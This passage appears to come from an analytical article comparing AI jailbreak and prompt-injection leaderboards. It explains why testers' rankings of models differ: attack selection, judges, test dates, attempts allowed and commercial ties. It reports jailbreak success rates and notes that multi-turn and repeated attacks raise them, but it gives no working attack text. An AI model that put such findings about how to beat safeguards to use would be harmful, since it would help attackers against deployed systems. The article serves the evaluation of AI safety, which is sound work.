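Chance can't explain this. If the exploits were independent, the margin of error on 0DIN's rate would be about 2.5 percentage points. Which model came last is less certain, because 465 of the 1,385 exploits (34%) worked on Grok 4.20, close enough to the last-placed model's rate that the difference could be luck. But only 18% worked on Gemini 3.5 Flash, the third most vulnerable model.

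0DIN reports a rate and F5 an index, and nothing justifies converting F5's 93.21 into a failure rate of 6.79%. But the difference in units alone wouldn't move a model from near the top of a ranking to the bottom.

Differences in the attacks are a more likely cause. F5 describes its index as a measure of resistance to common attacks. 0DIN uses exploits that its researchers discovered and it then validated, and it rejects 83% of submissions. Cisco's success rate against GPT-5.4 rose ninefold when the attacker could continue the conversation. A model like that could do well against simple attacks and badly against more elaborate ones.

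The selection of exploits could widen the gap. If researchers developed many of 0DIN's exploits against OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 would look unusually weak. 0DIN could check this by recalculating each model's rate without the exploits first found on that model or its predecessors.

The test date may matter too, because OpenAI could have changed the safeguards around GPT-5.4 between the two tests. F5's list includes Claude Fable 5.1, so F5 must have updated it since September, and 0DIN's rankings combine 40 scans and change continuously. Even within its own list, 0DIN did not give every model the same test. It used 1,385 exploits on GPT-5.4 and 1,683 on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

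The judges' effect is the hardest to assess from the published figures. F5 and 0DIN could measure it by scoring each other's stored responses. If their verdicts matched, the disagreement would have to come from differences in the attacks or the test dates.

0DIN's rankings also show how grouping models changes the order. In its list of the most jailbroken model families over six months, GPT comes fifth, behind Grok, Gemini Flash, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet. GPT-5.4 looks much better in that list than in the ranking of individual models.

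### Rankings at one attempt and at 100

Two testers can also rank models differently because they allow different numbers of attempts. In the launch chart for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 was slightly easier to break than Gemini 3 Pro at one attempt (12.6% versus 12.5%), but Gemini 3 Pro was easier to break at 100 attempts (92.0% versus 87.8%).

Even much larger gaps between models could in principle reverse with more attempts. If repeated attempts at a goal are independent and equally likely to succeed, extra attempts don't raise the violation rate when a few goals always succeed and the rest never do, and they raise it most when all goals are equally hard. On Gray Swan's chemical benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-attempt rate of 1.4% could therefore end up anywhere from 1.4% to 76% after 100 attempts, and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% anywhere from 5.7% to 99.7%. Because these ranges overlap, the single-attempt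 results don't establish which model would be safer against a persistent attacker.

A model would need a single-attempt rate under about 0.06% to be certain of staying below Gemini 4 Neon at 100 attempts. The ranking is less likely to reverse than these limits suggest, because the same goals probably tend to be hard for both models. But Faisal reports that Gray Swan found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure, so success rates at 10 and 100 attempts would be well worth publishing.

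One firm's figures for one model can differ for similar reasons, as they do for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The model failed on 11.4% of messages in the Hazard Hunt contest. Faisal gives its result on Gray Swan's prompt-injection test as 94.3% "of 15 attempts", which presumably means that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 94.3% of scenarios. That requires an average success rate of at least 17% per attempt, again assuming independent attempts. The two tests used different attacks and units, so the figures don't contradict each other.

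### Commercial ties and disclosure

Most of these testers sell something to AI developers or to companies that worry about AI security.

| Tester | Ties | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks | Free data and a log of changes, but private test items |
| Artificial Analysis | Developed its list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from 24 other organisations | Names its five component tests and the models it ranks |
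| Scale AI | Red-teams models for frontier laboratories, businesses and public bodies | Describes the prompts and judge, but doesn't name the six models |
| FAR.AI | A nonprofit that has red-teamed GPT-5 and worked with developers on fixes | Technical report, with some attacks held back |
| PromptArmor | Sells AI security services | Named models, with confidence intervals |
| F5 Labs | Part of a company that sells AI security products | Scores for the ten highest-ranked models |
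| 0DIN | Runs the exploit feed that its rankings promote | Number of exploits tried and number that worked |

Faisal adds that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. Its work with Nvidia evidently didn't lead to a favourable result, since Nvidia's Nemotron was the easiest model to break in Hazard Hunt. A possible conflict is harder to rule out in Gray Swan's December 2 changelog entry, which lists prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". If that version is Gray Swan's own product, the firm is ranking itself alongside other developers, and an outside tester should repeat the result.

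F5 states in another edition of its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* that its own red-teaming product powers the scores. PromptArmor advertises its high success rates against frontier models as an advantage over other benchmarks. A firm that sells protection has a reason to choose attacks that work, which could raise every rate without favouring any developer. That would be another reason to trust PromptArmor's ranking more than its percentages.

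Some testers also share material. The Safety Index includes a version of FORTRESS, a benchmark that Scale Labs, Scale's research arm, created to test safeguards against risks to national security and public safety. Scale and Gray Swan also both supported the list of risks behind the index. Agreement between Scale's results and the Safety Index would therefore be somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests. Scale also has a research agreement with NIST's AI centre. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) explains that government experts helped to shape a chemistry benchmark under that agreement.

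Ties between testers and developers can affect the measurements even when everyone is honest. Scale Labs warned on an older leaderboard that its red teamers might write more effective jailbreaks for models they knew well. It had the red teamers practise on three models outside the leaderboard and excluded the 212 practice prompts from the test.

Reporting weaknesses to a developer can instead make a team's later attacks less successful. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* says that FAR.AI's red teaming of GPT-5 and its disclosure of another benchmark prompted fixes at OpenAI and Google. If OpenAI carried those fixes over to GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI's later attacks may have worked less well than those of an equally skilled team that had never shared its methods. The fixes would still be real, but FAR.AI's result would be weaker evidence of how well the model resists attacks that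 OpenAI hadn't seen.
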